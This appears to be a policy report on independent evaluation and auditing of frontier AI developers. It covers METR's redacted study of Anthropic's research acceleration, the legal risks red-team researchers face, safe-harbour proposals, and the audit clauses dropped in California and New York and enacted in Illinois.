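In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Basu describes it as industry self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive,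 Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed example of what an invited evaluator can do is a study by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, capabilities could improve faster than people can check them.

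METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR held about 15 interviews with staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

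Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models were crucial to the result. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and otherwise progressed at its old pace, but that argument fails once the internal models are included. An outsider with black-box access to Anthropic's public products could not have found this out.

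Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

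METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but was much less sure of this figure. It also collected weaker evidence, such as informal polls in which staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR gave these polls little weight. Researchers can write code much faster and still have to wait just as long for a training run.

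The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal writing. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In the unpublished version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, Brinsa reports. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the unpublished one.

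METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. That is unfortunate, because anyone forecasting the next year would want to read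 it.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, and a published account of how Anthropic sped up its research might help competitors speed up theirs. But the information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so the company has both commercial and safety reasons to keep it secret, and nobody outside can tell how much each one mattered.

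In May 2026, METR published its view that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Given this earlier criticism, the redactions are not a sign that METR is lenient with the company.

An evaluator with less access can sometimes publish more of what it saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company redacted nothing. They had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, while their colleagues on the acceleration study had seen training data, forecasts and unreleased results that competitors would want.

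Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argues that deep access for evaluators is a substitute for publishing information that would help competitors or criminals.

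Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this substitute is good enough yet. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, before the acceleration study came out. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators must rely on their own judgement, other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and develop better standards. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

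### What a legal right would have changed

A statutory right would have made the biggest difference before the study began, by letting the evaluator choose which company to study. METR studied Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that OpenAI, Google and Meta have also let METR examine their internal models. But none of them has to accept an 11-week study of how fast its research is going, and a company with alarming results has more reason to refuse than one with reassuring results.

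The right might not have made the report more public, because experts the European Commission appoints under the EU AI Act must also keep business secrets confidential. But a government body would have seen the redacted evidence and could have checked METR's reasoning.

A British parliamentary committee is now trying to obtain the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at Anthropic, without a law written for that purpose. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day in a letter of the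 same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence is much weaker as a reason for not showing it to a committee in private, because competitors would see it only if it leaked. That could happen, however, and politicians sometimes publish what they obtain. Byrne's committee can formally demand documents but has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by an American company. The US Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. But the House Judiciary Committee released the European Commission's decision on X after obtaining it by subpoena. A law that named a regulator, limited who could see the material and punished leaks would protect Anthropic better than a subpoena.

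### Terms of service and computer crime

A developer's terms of service typically forbid users to bypass its safeguards, and many safety tests consist of trying to do that. The usual penalty for uninvited researchers is a suspended account. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film frames. The ban involved no court and immediately stopped the tests on that account.

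A company can also sue for breach of contract. The data firm hiQ won a series of rulings that let it keep scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had studied hate speech on the site. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had been paying lawyers for eight months.

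American researchers have feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 more than any other law. It criminalises obtaining information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, and lets victims sue. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a company could make almost any test a crime by forbidding it in its terms.

Two rulings have made that reading much less likely. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, a method much like the paired applications that New York's bias auditors have no right to submit. The researchers feared prosecution because the sites banned fake profiles. A federal judge in Washington, DC concluded that merely breaking a public website's terms was not a crime under the Act, but the ruling does not bind other courts.

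In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason for using it was improper. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. By this logic, a ChatGPT subscriber who asks a forbidden question does not break the Act, because the subscriber is entitled to use ChatGPT.

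The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or can also be a term in a contract. It is also unclear whether a model's refusal is a gate, because the researcher may use the model but the company has tried to block that answer. Researchers take a greater risk if they open a new account after a ban. In a 2016 case brought by Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to use the site after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its computers.

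Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy helps someone testing whether a chatbot leaks passwords, but it is less clear that it covers someone testing whether the chatbot is racist. It does not stop companies from suing, and the department can change it at any time. The June 2026 executive order also told prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That instruction is aimed at criminals, but prosecutors may at first have trouble telling them from researchers who test whether an AI agent will break into a computer.

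Companies have sometimes described adversarial prompts as hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI meant that the newspaper had used prompts designed to make ChatGPT reproduce *Times* articles.

### The copyright exemption refused in 2024

US copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software. A researcher could therefore be liable without copying anything. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act, so if a court counted each of 3,000 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the minimum award would be $600,000. It is doubtful that jailbreaking violates Section 1201, because a jailbreak gets a model to answer and does not obviously unlock its software, but few academics would want to test the question in court.

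Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The exemption for security research works best for devices the researcher owns. It is of little use for a model running on the developer's computers, because it requires permission from the computers' owner. In the round that ended in October 2024, advocates asked for a new exemption to protect research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting such research.

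The Librarian refused the exemption after the Register concluded that the researchers' main problems, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. Even with an exemption, a company could still have closed a researcher's account. The refusal therefore does not mean that jailbreaking a chatbot breaks copyright law. The Register suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

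### Proposals for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, so that a developer could not quietly exclude its critics. Anyone suspended could appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

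The second promise matters more in researchers' daily work. Lawsuits against AI researchers are rare, but a safety filter can suspend an account automatically because a researcher's request for bomb-making instructions looks the same as a terrorist's. This is also the main difficulty with the proposal, because if a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim. Vetting deals with this, but it takes time and favours people at well-known universities.

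A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025), written by many of the same researchers, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a centre that passes each report to every company it might affect. The centre is needed because the same flaw can affect several companies' products. In 2023, researchers found strings of characters that defeated the safeguards of freely downloadable models, and some of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, so telling only one company would have left the others exposed.

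### What companies have promised

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. Several already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Anyone whose findings embarrassed either company would have had to trust it to judge the researcher's good faith fairly. After seeing an early draft of the group's proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety.

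Reward programmes for outside testers have mostly covered a narrow range of problems. Google's 2025 programme for AI products excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product instead. Anthropic paid up to $25,000 that year for jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden questions, but testers had to apply or be invited. A finding that Claude gave worse advice to women would not have qualified for this reward.

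In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for many technology companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it, but it does not protect researchers from companies that have not adopted it. Signatories of the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against evaluators they have admitted. A company's own policy can be more generous than either, but the company can usually change it at any time.

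### A safe harbour does not provide access

Even a perfect safe harbour would only let researchers use the public product without fear. How much that helps depends on what they want to know:

| Research question | Is a safe harbour enough? | What else the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot give worse medical advice to people who write in broken English? | Yes | Nothing |
| Can a user talk the chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent? | Mostly | A safe way to report the answer |
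| Would the model still refuse if the developer removed its separate safety filter? | No | A version without the filter |
| How often do real users ask for help with suicide? | No | The company's usage records |
| Is an unreleased model speeding up the company's research? | No | Internal records and staff interviews |

A safe harbour requires less of a company than access does, because the company does not have to build or hand over anything. It also carries less risk of leaked secrets, the objection developers raise most often to outside access. A safe harbour is therefore easier to ask for, and it would help with a good deal of useful research on bias and jailbreaks.

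An access right can also fail without a safe harbour. If a law gave a university the right to query a model 100,000 times but let the developer suspend accounts for suspicious prompts, the university might lose its access within hours. The European Commission's decision on X covered both the company's duty to provide data and its terms of service.

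## How California and New York dropped their audit clauses, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, lawmakers in California and New York wrote three bills that would have required the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, California's SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law after lawmakers removed their audit clauses. None of the three clauses gave researchers or civil society groups a right to examine a model.

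### SB 1047 and its yearly audit

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The final text required yearly audits from January 1, 2026 (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, 2024).

The auditor would have checked whether the developer had met the bill's safety duties. These required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The auditor would therefore have had to consider whether the precautions were good enough, which an audit can avoid if it only checks whether the developer followed its own plan.

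The bill entitled the auditor to see unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit. These would have included the company's safety protocol and its test records, which had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. But the clause did not mention access to the model. An auditor could have read how the company tested its model for knowledge of bioweapons, but might have had to argue for permission to repeat the test.

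The auditor's report would have listed any violations and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The company would have had to publish the report and send a copy to the state's Attorney General. It could have redacted both copies to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full version. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, lets employers publish only a summary.

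A state agency was to write binding rules for these audits by January 1, 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. The first auditors would have had to rely on the field's few "best practices."

### The veto did not mention audits

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but his message did not object to audits. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his main arguments. He thought regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using AI in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about where the technology was heading.

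OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, while Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His stated reasons for the veto would have applied equally to a version of the bill without audits, though he may have had private doubts about the audits.

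### The California Report's case for outside evaluation

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. It proposed a principle of "trust but verify," under which companies would disclose how they manage risks and others would check those disclosures, but it did not endorse any bill.

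The report argued that disclosure was not enough because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand their own technology. It compared AI with the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious long-term harm. It suggested that independent assessors could have given policymakers solid evidence early enough to limit the damage.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes passages in which the report gives three advantages of third-party evaluation. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company could hire. They come from more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

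These are mostly arguments for giving access to independent researchers. The report classes evaluators under contract to a developer as "second-party", which would have included the auditor in SB 1047. A yearly audit by one hired firm could still have been useful, but it would not have given access to the thousands of outsiders the report had in mind, who would have needed an access right or a safe harbour.

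The report also recorded objections from people who commented on a draft in March 2025. They said that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The trouble with access is as much a reason to create a legal right of access as it is a reason to wait.

### SB 53 gains an audit clause

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, 2025, he announced that it would also require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called the bill "a work in progress" and did not list an audit requirement.

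A week later he agreed to add one. In its analysis for a hearing on July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Under its amendment, large developers would have hired an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2030 to answer two questions:

1. Had the developer substantially complied with its own safety protocol?
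2. Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?

The second question would have discouraged developers from making promises too vague to break. But neither question covered whether the protocol was good enough, so the audit was narrower than the one in SB 1047. The auditor could see everything the developer had produced to comply with the law and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team had to include at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with expertise in the technical safety of AI models.

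The public would also have learned less than under SB 1047. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days, and the Attorney General would have included anonymised information from these summaries in a yearly report. The summaries would have been exempt from public records requests, so Californians might have learned that a developer had broken its safety protocol, but not which developer. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of at most $10,000, a small fraction of what Brundage and colleagues think even a limited frontier audit would cost.

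The committee chose 2030 because there were too few auditors. It argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when ordinary economic forces do not, and that a four-year wait would give firms time to prepare.

New York's RAISE Act also influenced the committee, which thought the act's audit duty was arguably the biggest difference between the two states' bills. But New York's lawmakers had already removed that duty five weeks earlier, and the committee's footnote links to an older version of the bill.

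### What California enacted instead

The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025 without the audit clause, and Newsom signed it on September 29. The committee had explained in detail why it wanted audits, but the legislature does not appear to have published any reason for dropping them.

The opposition letters quoted in the committee's analysis responded to the text of July 8, before the audit clause existed, so they give no reason for its removal. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, said that the bill demanded "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" and that publishing so much detail could help competitors and attackers. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce offered to negotiate. It wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. It also asked that companies be allowed to rely on their existing model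 documentation, with a summary of their evaluations and of third-party assessments, "if any". The coalition evidently expected outside assessment to remain optional.

The bill's supporters were not asking for audits at that point either. Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies praised SB 53 for following four of the California Report's recommendations, which concerned safety protocols, test results, incident reports and whistleblowers. They also stressed that the bill required little more than large companies were already doing voluntarily. The audit clause was added late and would not have taken effect until 2030, which may have made it easy to give up in negotiations.

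Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened the law after the tech industry lobbied against it. Lobbying is a plausible reason the audit clause was dropped, but the timing does not prove it. Lawmakers may also have decided it was too early to require audits from an industry that barely existed.

Some disclosure requirements about outside evaluators remained. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third parties can comply by saying so.

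The July version would have required more detail:

- how much access the evaluators had before release, and for how long
- whether they were independent of the developer
- any limits the developer placed on the assessment
- any limits on what the evaluators could tell the public or officials

With these details, readers could have distinguished a month of testing by an independent laboratory from three days of testing by a contractor forbidden to discuss the results. The enacted wording makes it easier for a developer to describe both the same way.

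The July version also banned contracts that would stop an outside evaluator from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. The enacted law's whistleblower protections are for the developer's own safety staff. Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The committee had added the audit clause partly to strengthen it.

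### New York removes its audit duty before the vote

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version later that month. Much of the original audit clause, as published by the New York State Assembly, matches SB 1047 almost word for word. An auditor would have seen unredacted materials and reported on compliance. The developer would have published a redacted report and given the Attorney General the full version on request.

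New York's audits would have started sooner, however. The duty would have applied when the law took effect, 90 days after enactment, or 90 days after a company first became a large developer. The bill did not require any state agency to write audit standards, so a company and its auditor would have had to decide between themselves what "best practices" meant.

Sources disagree about when New York dropped this duty. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the requirements of the bill that the legislature had passed, and the Californian committee made the same mistake. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly reports that audits were in the bill as introduced but not in the final law. The successive versions of the bill, which New York calls prints, show more precisely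 when the duty disappeared:

| Version | Date | Audit duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | March 2025 | Yes |
| A print | May 16 in the Assembly, June 3 in the Senate | Probably |
| B print | June 9, 2025 | No |
| Text passed by the legislature (the B print) | June 12, 2025 | No |

The dates come from the bill histories in Plural Policy (2025) and PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). The evidence about the A print is indirect. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) mentions audits in a summary labeled with the A print's number. But it also gives the March date, so it may describe the original version. The Californian committee's footnote also links to the A print. If both sources relied on the A print's text, lawmakers removed the audit duty in the last few days before the vote.

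The B print, published as the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still contains traces of the audit clause. The original bill required a safety protocol to be clear enough for the developer "or a third party" to check whether the developer had followed it. The B print requires the protocol to enable the developer "or third party" to comply with the law, although the law places no duties on third parties. It also still requires developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, but it gives no third party a right to see them.

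Neither the B print nor the bill histories give a reason for the change. The B print also lacks the original's whistleblower protections, so lawmakers may have been cutting the bill back generally to get it passed rather than singling out audits.

### Hochul's rewrite came later

New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass after the governor signs the original bill. Governor Kathy Hochul has used them on about one in seven bills, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). City & State New York (2025) describes her proposal for the RAISE Act as "a complete rewrite" and says that legislative leaders strengthened it before she signed the bill on December 19, 2025.

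The resulting amendment became law on March 27, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amendment's text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the whole article that the legislature had passed and identifies that article as the B print, so Hochul had no audit duty to remove.

The companies did lobby hard. Gounardes's announcement of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), says that the bill succeeded despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", although as its sponsor he had reason to emphasise the opposition. But the audit clause was gone by June, so lobbying over Hochul's later decision cannot explain its removal. Companies may also have lobbied lawmakers before then.

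New York's final law requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to the same New York State Senate announcement. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, to enforce the law and write rules. The state will therefore have staff to check developers' claims, which could partly make up for the lack of auditors.

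*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the law leaves outside assessment almost entirely to developers' discretion, and calls for mandatory independent assessment. The objection is fair and applies to California's law too. A later bill, published by the New York State Senate, would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. This requirement is similar to the clause California had dropped. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to enact an audit mandate of this kind.

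### How each clause ended

| Audit clause | Stage removed | Stated reason | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: yearly from 2026 | Vetoed with the whole bill, September 2024 | None about audits; Newsom objected to the bill's scope and lack of evidence | Nothing at first; an expert group whose report shaped SB 53 |
| RAISE Act: yearly from the law's start | By the B print of June 9, 2025, three days before passage | None found in the bill's texts or histories | A description of how developers use third parties, and a state enforcement office |
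| SB 53: yearly from 2030 | Between the July 2025 hearing and passage in September | No published reason known | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators were involved |

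## The Illinois audit mandate of 2026

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the first US state law to require recurring outside audits of frontier AI developers. The audits start in 2028. California and New York removed similar requirements from their own bills.

The Act's main addition to the laws in the other two states is the audit. The rest mostly follows those laws, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, report on the risks of each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

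### Who needs an audit, and of what

The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a large company can therefore qualify.

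The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks and risk reports. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly than the clause does, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

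Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could make the audit more useful than a check of paperwork, because an Illinois auditor could compare these public statements with the developer's internal records, as METR did with Anthropic's statements about its research speed.

### The developer chooses the auditor

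The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

Illinois does not approve auditors and, unlike the EU under its Digital Services Act, does not limit how long a company can keep the same one. The law bars auditors from having a "financial interest" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a firm could sell a developer safety advice and then audit the results.

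The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the developer passes a version on to the state. The Act does not give auditors the right to warn officials directly, and its whistleblower protections are for employees. An auditor that found a serious problem could be bound by a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

### Can the auditor demand access to the model?

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Internal test results and records of release decisions would normally qualify. The developer can make the auditor read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to write the detailed report that the Act requires.

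The clause does not mention testing or access to the model or its weights. An auditor could argue that some promises cannot be checked from documents alone. For example, if a framework promised that a safety filter would block 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, the auditor might reasonably want to test the filter with sample requests. The list of materials is open-ended, so this argument has some chance of succeeding.

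The argument is probably weak, though. "Materials" most naturally means documents, and the permitted restrictions on copying and removing them fit documents best. The drafters also knew how to describe outside testing, because their definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available to a third party mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it, but they put no similar words in the audit clause. An auditor therefore has no clear right even to black-box access beyond what any customer can buy, and a right to white-box access is even less likely. A developer could grant either kind of access by contract, or promise it in its framework, which the Act would then require the developer to follow.

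It is also unclear what happens if a developer refuses to hand over a document. The Act penalises a developer that fails to get the required audit, and the Attorney General could argue that an audit without essential materials does not count. The auditor cannot sue, because the Act creates no private right of action. The auditor can still record the refusal in its report, which must describe the information it reviewed.

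Researchers and civil society groups gain no access to models or internal records. They can read what developers publish, including machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, and anyone can report a serious incident to the state. If officials obtain an unredacted audit report or the auditor's working papers, the state's freedom of information law exempts those documents from disclosure.

### What the report contains and who can read it

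In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 and describe any material deviations, with explanations and recommendations. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for its framework have enough authority. The report lists the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

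Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where possible, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

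The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. Officials can request the report, but the developer can make the same redactions for them. The Attorney General might be able to obtain the full version in a lawsuit, whereas under California's SB 1047 a request would have been enough.

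### A weak safety plan can pass

The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as how the developer sets its danger thresholds and secures its model weights. It sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer can comply with an inadequate plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said the next step would be for outsiders to judge models' risks and readiness for release (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

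A company can also pass the audit by making vague promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input", a commitment it cannot break. California's abandoned clause would have required the auditor to point out unclear promises. Illinois has no such requirement, although an auditor could still point them out in its recommendations.

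### A developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose a developer has trained a model above the computing threshold and had revenue of $600 million in both 2026 and 2027. Its duty to hire an auditor begins on January 1, 2028. If its revenue instead first exceeded $500 million in 2027, it first qualifies on January 1, 2028 and gets another 90 days, until March 31. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first report could arrive late in 2028 or even in 2029.

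The developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend four weeks testing each new model for knowledge of biological weapons. The auditor reads the contracts and finds that the experts had only one week with the latest model. It does not need access to the model to discover this. The auditor delivers its report on September 1, 2028, and the developer has until October 1 to publish it.

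The public would probably learn that the developer had broken its promise on testing time, along with the developer's explanation and the auditor's advice. The developer could redact the experts' findings by arguing that they would help someone build a weapon. Readers would know that the test was too short but not whether the model was dangerous. If the framework had said only that the developer "may" consult outside experts, the auditor would have had no deviation to report.

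Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, so the audit could give the Attorney General grounds to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or about 0.17% and 0.5% of this developer's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $18 million for this developer. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the Illinois maximums would be about 0.002% and 0.005% of revenue.

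Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalties. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a frontier audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so a developer might save about as much by skipping its first audit as it would pay in fines. It would also attract bad publicity and face a higher maximum fine the next year.

### Sixteen days from amendment to final vote

SB 315 was a dormant bill on another subject until May 11, 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment replacing its entire text. The House gave final approval on May 27. Two versions of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) show that the audit clause changed considerably between those dates. The later version, dated May 19, contains the audit terms that became law.

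| | May 11 version | May 19 version and final law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None listed | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest |
| Access | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Findings | Any identified noncompliance | Substantial compliance and material deviations |
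| Copy for state officials on request | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted for trade secrets, security and other reasons |

The rewrite made auditors more credible but gave the state less information. It followed a complaint from the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) attributes the changes to recommendations and requests by the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The article does not specify who asked for which change, so it is unclear who wanted to limit what officials could see.

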